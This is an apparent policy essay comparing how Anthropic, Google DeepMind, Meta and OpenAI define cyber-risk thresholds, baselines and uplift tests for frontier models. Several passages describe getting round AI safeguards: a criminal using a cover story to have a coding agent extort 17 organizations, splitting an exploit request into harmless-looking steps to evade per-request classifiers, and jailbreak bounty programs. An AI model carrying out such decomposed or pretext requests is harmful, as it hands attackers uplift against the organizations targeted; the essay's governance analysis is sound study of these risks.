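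No threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy required Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. The post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* collects the system card's findings under the policy. Anthropic judged the risk from known types of weapons very low and the risk from new types low, and found that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated research. It rated the risk from the model's own misalignment very low, though higher than for earlier models. The assessment did not cover cyber capability, and the policy had no threshold for it, although Zhang describes Mythos Preview as a model that its developer withheld after it crossed a high threshold.

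Another rule in version 3 comes somewhat closer to covering cyber capability. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, the company must have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and must delay release if necessary. A worldwide cyberattack could be a catastrophe, but the rule ties the argument to Anthropic's recommendations for the industry, which cover only the four listed capabilities, so the company could have satisfied the rule without discussing hacking.

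Keeping version 2.2 would not have changed much, because it only committed Anthropic to consider tiered access. The compliance framework had cyber tiers, one of which may have called for stronger safeguards. But *Section 1* cites the model's abilities as the reason and doesn't mention a tier, so the decision to restrict release appears to have been a judgment about this particular model.

Version 3 required Anthropic to publish a risk discussion when it publicly deployed a significantly more capable model. Anthropic did so on April 7, but some partners had already been using the model for several weeks. The post about the missing risk discussion argues that this earlier access was probably also a public deployment, which would make the discussion late. Anthropic had not defined "public deployment", so the dispute has no clear answer. The argument for counting the early access is fairly strong,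 because a model that misbehaved on the systems of companies such as Microsoft and Google could affect a large part of the internet.

Under the policy, Anthropic has a similar duty for models it uses only internally, but only for significant risks in the four categories. If a model's only new danger was that it was much better at breaking into networks, Anthropic could therefore use it internally without publishing a discussion. The sabotage category could apply, however, if the model might attack Anthropic's own systems.

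### Three classes of request

The system card also sorts cyber requests into three classes: prohibited uses, high-risk dual use, and dual use. High-risk dual use, such as developing exploits, has some benign purposes but could cause significant harm in an attack. Dual use covers work that is often benign but could still do harm, such as detecting vulnerabilities.

These classes combine function with likely use. Anthropic assigns each function, such as writing an exploit or looking for a flaw, to a class by considering how often people request it for good reasons and how much damage an attacker could do with it. Unlike a capability threshold, which applies to a whole model, the classes apply to each request separately, so one user's requests can fall into different classes.

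The PHP work by Calif's researchers would have moved from dual use, when they searched the code for flaws, to high-risk dual use, when they built the working attack, even though they needed the attack to show that the flaw mattered. Anthropic did not block such requests from its Glasswing partners because it had already decided to trust them. It planned to block prohibited uses and most high-risk dual use in later, generally released models with strong cyber abilities. Under that plan, a team like Calif's could have used a generally released model to find the flaw but would probably have needed special access to write the exploit.

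In the invented hospital case, a criminal posed as a security tester and asked for an exploit. Blocking the whole class would have stopped him whatever story he told. This is the main advantage of sorting by function, because a false story takes an attacker almost no effort. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who gave an AI coding agent a cover story in early 2025 and used the agent to extort 17 organizations in one month.

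Classifying requests one at a time works less well when an attacker splits the work across several requests. He could ask the model to review some code for mistakes, then to explain why a certain input crashes the program, and then to write a test that reproduces the crash. Each request resembles ordinary programming, but together the answers may give him most of what he needs for an exploit. A monitor has to consider the whole conversation, and sometimes several accounts, to see what he is building.

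### Fable 5 and the test for jailbreaks

In June 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two forms (Anthropic, 2026). Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had additional safeguards that blocked tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 lacked those additional safeguards. A threshold based only on capability would rate both forms the same because they shared an underlying model, even though Fable 5 posed much less risk if its safeguards held.

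Anthropic published more about those safeguards when it restored worldwide access to Fable 5, which the Commerce Department had forced it to withdraw in June. By then it sorted requests into four classes, which SecurityBrief New Zealand lists as prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. The safeguards allow, monitor or block a request depending on its class. Anthropic wanted defenders to be able to scan their own code. It asked outsiders to comment on the boundaries it had set and invited security researchers to submit jailbreaks.

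Anthropic worked with its Glasswing partners to draft a scale that uses uplift to rate those jailbreaks. A jailbreak is severe only if it gives an attacker something beyond what is already widely available, or materially reduces the expertise, time or resources that a harmful task requires. IT Brief New Zealand describes Anthropic's example, Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in 2021. Getting a model to find Log4Shell before then would have helped attackers enormously, but doing so now adds nothing because ordinary scanners and existing models can already find it.

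A moving baseline makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it would be risky as a test for releasing models because each release would raise the baseline for the next. OpenAI's 2021 baseline avoids this problem.

On September 1, Anthropic again released a model in two forms. Its *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1, which is for general use and has restrictions on some biology and cybersecurity tasks, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has a different level of safeguards.

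### Judgment without a fixed threshold

The Mythos Preview decision is a good argument for letting a company use its judgment. Anthropic withheld its most capable model from the public and gave defenders a head start, even though no cyber threshold required it to. It could also consider facts that a capability threshold would normally leave out, such as the large number of open vulnerabilities. OpenAI had detailed definitions, but it still had to decide what "many" and "hardened" meant before it could rate Astra.

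Fixed thresholds also give the people reporting results a reason to understate any finding that would automatically block a release. According to thezvi, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky saw it as an advantage that the new risk reports do not block anything, because the people writing them are then more likely to be candid. That argument is plausible, but it works only if a candid report of danger changes what the company does.

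Outsiders can do little to check whether it does. Critics could compare OpenAI's continued work on Astra after August 7 with the words "halt further development", but they had no similar commitment against which to judge Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview. No cyber rule in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would have prevented it from releasing the model to everyone in April, and none would prevent the release of a future model with the same abilities. The policy also gave no condition for ending the restriction, so an outsider could not tell whether a general release in June reflected better safeguards, progress with the repairs or pressure from competitors.

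Anthropic could have kept its flexibility and still published a criterion. For example, it could have promised to restrict any model that finds serious flaws faster than maintainers can fix them. Suppose a model finds 2,000 flaws, maintainers have fixed 1% of them by the announcement, and they can fix 300 more a month. Fixing the remaining 1,980 would take six to seven months. Anthropic could publish the number of unfixed flaws each month and explain any decision to widen access before they were all fixed. The criterion would need some adjustment, because a flaw in Linux matters more than one in an obscure program, and a model would keep finding new flaws while maintainers fixed the old ones. But it would measure the danger that worried Anthropic in April, and outsiders could follow it.

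Unlike the public, the EU's AI Office receives the unredacted framework. It can ask Anthropic which cyber tier Mythos Preview reached and whether the March revision changed that result.

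## Google DeepMind's uplift threshold and Meta's outcome thresholds

Google DeepMind and Meta both keep cyberattacks in their main safety policies, though Anthropic no longer does. Google DeepMind bases its threshold on how much a model would help an attacker. Meta sets its thresholds by starting with a catastrophe and working back to the abilities that could cause it.

### Google DeepMind's cyber level from 2024 to 2026

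Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024, uses capability thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. To set one, the company identifies the main ways a model could lead to serious harm, then works out the smallest set of abilities it would need to do so. Version 1.0 had two levels for cyberattacks. One covered a model that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly protected organizations. The other covered a model that could enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as those that disrupt national infrastructure.

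Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from February 2025, switched to a threshold based on cost. A model reached the "uplift" level if it significantly assisted high-impact attacks and reduced their overall cost or resources by "an order of magnitude or more", meaning at least tenfold. A footnote set the baseline as the AI technology and tools of 2024.

The tenfold figure lasted less than eight months. In September, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) replaced it with "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale", measured against a world without generative AI. The company also dropped the separate level for automated attacks on poorly protected organizations. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. The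 new cyber level may identify those threats better, but it is less exact because it no longer contains a number.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) did not change the wording of the cyber level. It added lower levels for "significant" but not severe harm from weapons and from models that might undermine human control, but it added no such level for cyberattacks. A model that helps criminals rob thousands of small firms could therefore do a lot of damage without reaching the cyber level, unless the losses together count as severe.

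| Version | What the model must do | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Enable an amateur to carry out severe attacks, or fully automate attacks on poorly protected organizations | None stated |
| 2.0, February 2025 | Cut the cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold, or drastically cut the cost of attacks on poorly protected organizations | AI tools of 2024 for the tenfold cut |
| 3.0, September 2025 | Give enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | No generative AI |
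| 3.1, April 2026 | Unchanged | Unchanged |

### What an evaluator would have to show

Under version 1.0, the company could test a model by giving it to people with no hacking experience and seeing whether they managed to take over a simulated power company. But a model could make professional criminals far more productive without reaching the threshold, as long as amateurs still failed.

The tenfold test covers professionals too, but it is hard to meet. Suppose an attack on an electricity distributor costs a criminal group $1 million with 2024 tools, including $500,000 for finding flaws and writing exploits. A model that did all of that work for free would only halve the total. A tenfold reduction means cutting the total by at least 90%, to $100,000 or less, so the model would have to make almost every stage cheaper, including moving through the network and avoiding detection.

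Google DeepMind's researchers have proposed evaluating models by how much they reduce the cost of attacks. Two teams can compare their cost estimates line by line, but a reduction in cost doesn't show how much harm will follow. An attack whose cost falls from $50 million to $5 million may still be affordable only to governments, while one whose cost falls from $50,000 to $5,000 comes within reach of many more criminals.

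The 2025 wording deals with this by referring to harm directly. Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, so an evaluator has to make the same kind of forecast that SB 1047 required. The level also resembles the example threshold that Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed, but it does not specify values for the added probability or the damage.

The phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" has two possible meanings. Suppose an attack counts as severe at $10 billion, and a model raises its yearly probability from 2% to 5%. The added expected harm is

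(0.05 − 0.02) × $10 billion = $300 million a year.

The model has reached the level if the phrase means any increase in expected severe attacks, but not if the added expected harm must itself be severe, because $300 million is far too little. The first interpretation fits the framework's purpose better, but even a tiny increase in probability would then count unless "sufficient" sets some minimum.

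Google DeepMind does not put a figure on "severe" either. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google and Meta, acknowledges in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that developers have no standard definition of the term. It gives tens of billions of dollars as an example of large-scale economic damage.

### The alert for Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google DeepMind also sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each critical level, because a model could reach that level between two rounds of testing. Early-warning evaluations test the abilities behind the company's risk scenarios to show how close a model is to a critical level.

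Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) describes the model as Google's most advanced for complex tasks at the time. The model reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. Google kept its mitigations in place.

An alert does not block a release, but under the version of the framework then in force, Google DeepMind had to assess how close the model was to the critical level, analyze the risk and prepare a response plan. Most plans center on safeguards, but a plan for a model that is still far from the level may only add testing. OpenAI handled its first uncertain case more strictly, treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

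Two months after the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, version 3.1 of the framework added that a response plan may include "updating the alert threshold" if the risk is acceptable and the model remains distant from the critical level. This is reasonable because every later model would reach a threshold set too low, and the alert would soon give the company no useful information. But the rule would also let a company move a threshold it found inconvenient. The framework gives no test score for the cyber alert or the critical level, so an outsider cannot use it to judge how far apart they are.

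*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review published by the research organization GovAI, calls the new version an improvement but criticizes its reliance on internal judgment. Google DeepMind does not specify when outside experts would take part, who can block a deployment or what happens when its own teams disagree. These omissions matter more for the current cyber level than they would have for the tenfold test, because the current level requires more judgment.

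### Meta's method of working back from a catastrophe

Meta published its first framework on February 3, 2025, the day before Google DeepMind's version 2.0. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a forum post about it, predicted several more frameworks within a week, because companies had made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul with a deadline at the next summit, in Paris.

Meta (2025) called its method "outcomes-led". The company first lists catastrophic outcomes to prevent. It then writes threat scenarios, which describe how someone might cause each outcome, and identifies the "enabling capabilities" that a model would need. Finally, it tests for those capabilities. Meta reasoned that models' abilities change quickly, while the disasters people want to avoid stay much the same.

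Meta required an outcome to meet four criteria, much like the ones OpenAI adopted two months later. The outcome had to be catastrophic, "net new" compared with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta also had to be able to trace a plausible path to it and simulate part of that path.

Meta listed three cyber outcomes:

- "Automated end-to-end compromise of a best-practice-protected corporate-scale environment", for example one that is fully patched and requires more than a password to log in.
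- "Automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-day vulnerabilities" in popular, well-protected software "before defenders can find and patch them".
- "Widespread economic damage to individuals or corporations via scaled long form fraud and scams".

For the break-in at a company, the scenario was an automated attack that ended in ransom or the theft of important trade secrets. The attack had to cost significantly less than services on the black market, take only a short time, or both. The enabling capability was solving difficult capture-the-flag problems as reliably as a professional. This makes early testing inexpensive, because a model that fails these problems is unlikely to take over a well-protected company. Only models that solve them need more realistic tests.

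Only the fraud outcome specifies damage. The other two describe what a model does, so they are closer to function-based definitions despite being called outcomes. A security firm that used a model to break into a client's network with permission would do almost everything the first outcome describes.

### What "uniquely enable" required

Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model was Critical if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk. "Uniquely enable" meant that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Meta would stop developing a Critical model, look for remaining barriers to the catastrophe and continue only after identifying adequate mitigations. A High model gave significant uplift toward a scenario without enabling it, and Meta would not release one until mitigations had reduced the risk to Moderate.

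The word "uniquely" made the Critical level very hard to reach. Suppose Meta and a rival each finish a model that can break into a fully patched company network without help. If the rival releases first, the scenario could occur without Meta's model, so Meta's model does not uniquely enable it. If both release on the same day and use the same rule, each can cite the other's model as a reason not to classify its own as Critical.

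Meta's model would not clearly have been High either, because High models did not enable any scenario, and this one does. It might even have counted as Moderate. Meta defined an uplift study as a comparison between people using the new model and a control group that could use "existing AI models", so the new model would add little if an equally good rival already existed. Read literally, the text could have allowed Meta to release a model that carries out a complete attack. Meta's leaders would presumably have noticed the problem, but fixing it would have required them to go beyond their own definitions.

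### The race between attackers and defenders

Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) observes that many developers' frameworks anticipate that AI could tip the balance between attackers and defenders. Meta's zero-day outcome was unusual because its definition included the race between attackers and defenders.

Anyone who exploits a zero-day has by definition done so before defenders found and patched it. The phrase "before defenders can" at the end of the threshold therefore adds something only if it refers to what defenders are able to do, which means comparing their speed with the attackers'.

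Suppose attackers need *a* days to find a flaw and build an exploit, and defenders need *d* days to find it and *r* days to repair it. If defenders get the model *h* days earlier, they win when

*h* + *a* > *d* + *r*.

In the PHP case, about eleven weeks passed between the discovery in early August and the patch on October 21. If attackers and defenders had received the same model on the same day and found the flaw equally quickly, the attackers would have had most of those eleven weeks to use it. If the defenders had received the model three months earlier, they could have patched the flaw first. The outcome would occur only in the first case, even though the model's abilities are the same in both.

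This helps anyone deciding how to release a model, because it gives weight to early access for defenders, but it makes testing harder. A developer can time its own model, but it would also have to predict how fast the maintainers of thousands of programs will work and which tools they will have. The definition also leaves out the delay between a patch's release and its installation. In the hypothetical hospital case, the vendor had already fixed the flaw, and the attackers got in because the hospitals had not installed the update.

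The threat scenario that Meta planned to test left out the race between attackers and defenders. It only required a model to find and exploit, cheaply or quickly, flaws that would take human experts a month or more to find. Meta could have considered defenders' speed later, when it checked whether any barriers to the catastrophe remained. It might then have treated fast patching as a barrier, written a new scenario that included it and rated the model again.

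### What Meta changed in 2026

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the first framework on April 7, 2026. Meta kept the method and the three cyber topics but rewrote most of the definitions.

| Part | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main causal test | "Uniquely enable" a threat scenario | "Substantially contribute to" one |
| Attack on an organization | Automated compromise of a network with best-practice protection | An easier or cheaper attack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss |
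| Protection assumed in that scenario | State of the art | Typical for that kind of organization |
| Zero-day outcome | Exploitation before defenders can find and patch the flaws | Exploitation that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss |
| Cost comparison | Mostly black-market prices | What is feasible without frontier AI |
| Critical | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
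| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |

"Substantially contribute" means the model is a material factor in the outcome. This mostly solves the problem of two equally capable models, because both can be material factors. "Uniquely enable" still applies in one of the ways a model can reach Critical, for risks that Meta cannot mitigate in the planned deployment.

The new definitions are based more consistently on harm, and they cover more ordinary attacks. The 2025 outcome required automation from start to finish, so it would not have covered the attack on the forty hospitals, where the group used a model to write one exploit and did the rest itself. The 2026 version could cover that attack if the model made it much cheaper or faster. However, Meta does not say how large a "significant financial loss" is, and its general criteria still require catastrophic effects.

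The changes to the last two rows of the table are smaller than they look from the new labels. Under the old framework, Meta could already release a High model after reducing the risk to Moderate. For a Critical model, Meta would first pause development under the old framework, but under the new one it can continue if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels.

Meta also published test thresholds, which the first framework lacked. A model first tries simple capture-the-flag challenges. If it scores at least 75% in any category when given ten attempts at each challenge, Meta provisionally rates it High for that type of deployment and holds the deployment until harder tests are complete. Ten attempts make the threshold much easier to reach, because a model with only about a 13% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75).

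The harder tests are closer to the harms Meta wants to prevent. One example of a High result is completing an attack on a simulated corporate network without setting off any alerts. Another is a working demonstration that an agent can exploit a critical flaw in popular software. GPT-6 Astra's attack on a widely used browser would probably have counted as the second, so Meta might have given a High rating to a model that OpenAI rated Critical. Meta also tests models according to how it plans to release them. If it will publish the weights, it adds fine-tuning to the tests, since users could then retrain the model.

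Meta's definition no longer depends on whether attackers or defenders gain the advantage, but Meta still partly considers this in its procedure. When a model reaches the cyber threshold, Meta promises to study how it affects attackers relative to defenders, taking into account their money, skill and motivation, and to consider giving defenders special access. This is easier to carry out than applying a definition that depends on which side gains the advantage, but Meta does not specify what result would prevent a release.

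### The moving baseline

When the baseline includes the latest rival models, a new model's measured uplift includes only the savings beyond what those models already provide. Suppose three successive models each cut the cost of an attack to a third of its previous level. Compared with 2024 tools, the reductions are 3-fold, 9-fold and 27-fold, so the third model meets Google DeepMind's old threshold of a tenfold reduction. Compared with its predecessor, each model achieves only a threefold reduction, so none of them meets the threshold.

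The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". In June 2025, its members used different baselines. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its first assessment of a model, before considering safeguards. Microsoft's baseline included models with freely available weights, and Meta's included other companies' frontier models. Amazon compared its models with public research and existing tools. OpenAI gave tools from 2021 as an example of a baseline for choosing which risks to track.

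Google DeepMind and Meta have since chosen baselines that leave out most or all AI. This fixes the problem in their definitions, though only partly for Meta, whose 2026 framework still describes uplift studies in which the control group can use existing AI models. A study that followed that description would measure uplift against a different baseline from the one in the threat scenarios.

After rating a model, Google DeepMind decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it may consider what other public models can do. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the company reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk. It could therefore still release a model that reaches the cyber level against a baseline with no AI, because a competitor's model lacks safeguards.

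The rule on protecting model weights has loosened in a similar way. Under version 2.0, Google DeepMind could lower its recommended security if widely available models have similar abilities and "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Since version 3.0, it can lower it if similar public models have weaker security, even if there is evidence that those models have caused harm.

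### The developers' reply

Developers have a serious argument for taking rivals into account. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a permanent baseline could hold back a careful company while others continue with weaker safeguards, and that companies may be unable to maintain such a baseline without common standards. The threat also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, withholding another does little to stop them and may deprive defenders of a useful tool.

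The argument is strongest for models whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can take those back. It is weaker for a rival model that runs on its developer's computers, because the developer can improve its safeguards or close accounts. A government can also intervene, as the Commerce Department did when it forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A company that had justified its release by pointing to Fable 5 would then have had the more dangerous product on the market.

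A second model also gives attackers another chance even if it is no more capable than the first. Suppose each of two models blocks 90% of attempts to get a working exploit, and an attacker tries both. If the safeguards fail independently, the chance of success rises from 10% to

1 − 0.9² = 19%.

With five such models, it is about 41%. The real increase would be smaller if a trick that defeats one model tended to defeat the others, but it would be zero only if the models failed in exactly the same cases.

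Rating models against a fixed baseline and choosing safeguards against a current one is a reasonable compromise. The rating then shows how far AI as a whole has changed what attackers can do, and the company can still respond to what attackers already have. But this restrains a company only if it must prove that a rival's release justifies an exception. The conditions in OpenAI's marginal-risk clause come closer to this than Google DeepMind's approach, which lists rival models among its ordinary considerations, although the EU's AI Office wants companies to reserve such clauses for exceptional circumstances.

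The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could promise safeguards at least as strict as the current industry standard and share enough information for others to compare them. This would help against a single careless company, but it would not stop a gradual decline across the industry, because the standard everyone promised to match would decline too.

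## Testing for harm and uplift before an attack happens

A developer that has a baseline still has to compare its model with it before any attack has happened. The EU code requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm but leaves most of the method to them.

### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues propose deriving capability thresholds from a limit on acceptable risk, a step most developers have skipped. Without such a limit, nobody knows how much risk a capability threshold allows, so a company could unknowingly accept far more expected damage from hacking than from biological weapons. A limit stated in deaths or dollars would apply to both. Setting the limit early also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing a finished model's results, that its risk is acceptable.

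They advise against letting risk estimates decide a release directly, partly because no one organization has all the relevant knowledge. Developers know what their models can do, while governments know more about attackers and weak points in infrastructure. Different people can estimate different steps, which makes it harder for a company to skew the result. For hacking, one assessor could estimate the number of capable gangs and another could estimate their chance of getting in, without either calculating the overall risk.

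The limit is hard to choose. Across industries and countries, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The limit also has to fit the number of scenarios it covers. US regulators once limited the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million for each of three dangers, then replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. A company that divided cyberattacks into nine scenarios and applied the full limit to each would accept nine times the risk it intended.

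Later work has mostly kept this approach and asked for more precision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines a framework whose cyber threshold matches Google DeepMind's wording and scores it 4% for setting a risk tolerance. It recommends that the company state the most risk it will accept in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) brought experts together to prepare a common standard for risk tiers, because developers' different tiers make it hard to see the overall risk or compare companies. Common tiers would still depend on good risk models, which cannot include a path to harm that nobody has written down. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

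### An example with attackers and defenders

Suppose criminals make 100 serious attempts a year to break into a certain kind of company. Two percent succeed, and each success costs $50 million. The expected loss, meaning the average over many such years, is

100 × 0.02 × $50 million = $100 million a year.

A new model then lets criminals triple their attempts and double their success rate. The expected loss rises to 300 × 0.04 × $50 million, or $600 million. If defenders also use the model and only 1% of attempts succeed, the expected loss is 300 × 0.01 × $50 million, or $150 million. The table applies three possible tests to these figures.

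| | No model | Only attackers use it | Both sides use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected successes a year | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| Expected loss a year | $100 million | $600 million | $150 million |
| Floor of $1 billion for a single incident | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| Floor of $500 million for the yearly total | Not reached | Reached | Not reached |
| Uplift test: expected loss at least doubles | Baseline | Reached (6 times) | Not reached (1.5 times) |

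No attack costs more than $50 million, so none comes near the single-incident floor, which is the same size as SB 53's. A model could add half a billion dollars a year in losses without any one attack reaching that floor.

The yearly floor does identify the worst case, but only on average. If the attempts are independent, then even with 12 expected successes, the actual total would fall below $500 million by chance in about one year out of four. A court reviewing such a year could conclude that the model had not caused the harm, even though the developer's forecast had been correct.

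The result of the uplift test depends on what the evaluator measures. If the test compares society's losses with and without the model, defenders' use of it lowers the result from 6 to 1.5. But a laboratory usually tests a model against a fixed set of targets, which do not improve when real defenders get the model. The laboratory would therefore find that the model doubled the attackers' success rate, whether or not defenders also used it.

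The same arithmetic can run backward to produce a capability threshold. Suppose a regulator will accept at most $350 million in added losses, for a total of $450 million, and expects 300 attempts with no help from defenders. The highest acceptable success rate is then

$450 million ÷ (300 × $50 million) = 3%.

The regulator would then set the threshold at the test score at which real criminals' success rate would rise from 2% to 3%. It is hard to link a test score to a real success rate.

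### Comparing people with and without a model

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give two groups of people the same tasks and let only one group use the model. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned the US research institute RAND to run such a test with less skilled attackers in mind. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the randomized trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants. Half could use AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants tried to complete three chains of tasks, each representing a whole attack.

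Most of the differences could have been due to chance. On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, but these differences were not statistically significant either. AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain, perhaps by teaching them the basics or encouraging them to continue.

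Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI, so those chains showed little about smaller gains, such as getting two-thirds of the way instead of half. The models' safeguards also affected the results. Half of the people with AI access had a request refused, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. The trial measured the models as ordinary users encounter them, so a criminal with a reliable jailbreak might have gained more.

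The results went out of date quickly. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful cyber knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. Human participants had struggled with the harder ones for up to eight hours, even with chatbot help.

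This retest was not randomized, but a second randomized trial would have added little. If novices almost never succeed alone and an agent succeeds for anyone who can install it, the uplift on these tasks is close to the maximum. By the time RAND published the original trial in late May 2026, models from April had already made its results out of date. A developer that relied on the trial as evidence that its next model was safe would have been badly wrong.

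It is also unclear who benefits most. In a three-day contest run by the training company Hack The Box, experienced teams gained more from AI than beginners, the reverse of RAND's result. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Teams with agents completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks as teams without them, and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams, while less skilled teams did worse with AI. The organizers did not assign the agents at random, so the teams that chose them may have differed in other ways. Still, a threshold based only on help to amateurs, like one of Google DeepMind's first two, would miss a fourfold gain among experts.

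A benchmark is easier to update than a human trial. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, presents a benchmark of eight attacks that "script kiddies", low-skill attackers who rely on other people's code, might realistically try. It divides each attack into harmless-looking steps and tests whether models will help with each one. Attackers can split harmful requests in the same way, which makes classifying requests one at a time unreliable. But a benchmark cannot show whether a real beginner would know how to divide the task or notice when the model's code was wrong.

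### Pricing the stages of an attack

Another way to measure uplift is to estimate the cost of each part of an attack and how much of that cost a model removes. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) developed this method at Google DeepMind in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They chose 13 historical attacks with exceptionally high impact, including WannaCry, Stuxnet and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. Ten of Google's offensive security experts then estimated what each stage would cost if a typical Google specialist repeated the attack without AI. The researchers converted days of work into dollars using a salary of $500,000, and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total resources.

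| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance: studying the target | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Weaponization: preparing malware or an exploit | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Delivery: getting it to the target | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Exploitation: using a vulnerability | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Installation: securing a foothold | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |
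| Command and control: directing the infected machines | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Actions on objectives: stealing or destroying | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |

Google DeepMind's former threshold required a tenfold cut in the cost of an attack. If a model did all the weaponization and reconnaissance for free in an attack with this average profile, 45% of the cost would remain, so the model would not meet that threshold.

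The dollar amounts are less reliable than the shares. Criminal gangs do not pay Google salaries, and their members may work more slowly or buy ready-made tools. One attack can also dominate an average. Without SolarWinds, the average cost of the last stage falls from $525,000 to $16,500. Because the researchers chose famous disasters, the figures may not fit ordinary ransomware.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges related to the bottlenecks, to find out which parts of an attack a model could make easier. It solved 6 of the 10 easiest challenges, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded in 40% of attempts at operational security, which includes avoiding detection, but only about 6% of attempts at exploiting vulnerabilities. Evaluators had paid much more attention to exploitation, so they may have overlooked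 the stages where models helped most.

The method has a gap here because a success rate on a challenge does not measure how much money a model would save an attacker. A model that solves a third of exploitation problems might save an attacker a third of the work, or almost none if a specialist has to check every answer. The researchers wanted to give each model a "cost differential score", but they instead published success rates and a map of possible savings by stage. The Gemini results now look dated compared with GPT-6 Astra's attacks on whole networks. The estimates of what attacks cost without AI should stay useful for longer because new models do not change them, and they could serve as a fixed baseline.

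### Turning benchmark scores into expected losses

Quantitative risk models try to connect test scores to damage. An early pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), divided a criminal attack on a large company into six parts but estimated only one of them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, then modeled nine complete scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The project was led by the research group SaferAI. For each scenario, the researchers calculated

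expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

An attack's chance of success is the product of the chances at each necessary step, so small gains at every step can combine into a large one. A five-step attack in which each step works 46% of the time succeeds about 2% of the time. Raising each step to 53% doubles that to about 4%, the same change as in the example above. A tester who looked at each step separately might not find any of these improvements alarming.

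The researchers first estimated each quantity for a world in which AI gave attackers no real help. Then they asked how it would change if a model could solve particular tasks from two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench uses real flaws from programs that pay people to report them. For ransomware attacks on small companies, nine security experts answered these questions, discussed their answers and revised them. Each expert had to give 50 estimates for this one scenario, with ranges and reasons. The researchers had approached 43 experts to find nine who would take part.

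For the other eight scenarios, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts. A human specialist checked the answers for implausible values. The team then drew many random combinations from the estimated ranges to produce a spread of possible losses.

The best AI of late 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, top-level espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible, and small decreases in several factors multiplied into a large drop. But part of the drop came from the method, because the simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which pulled down the averages.

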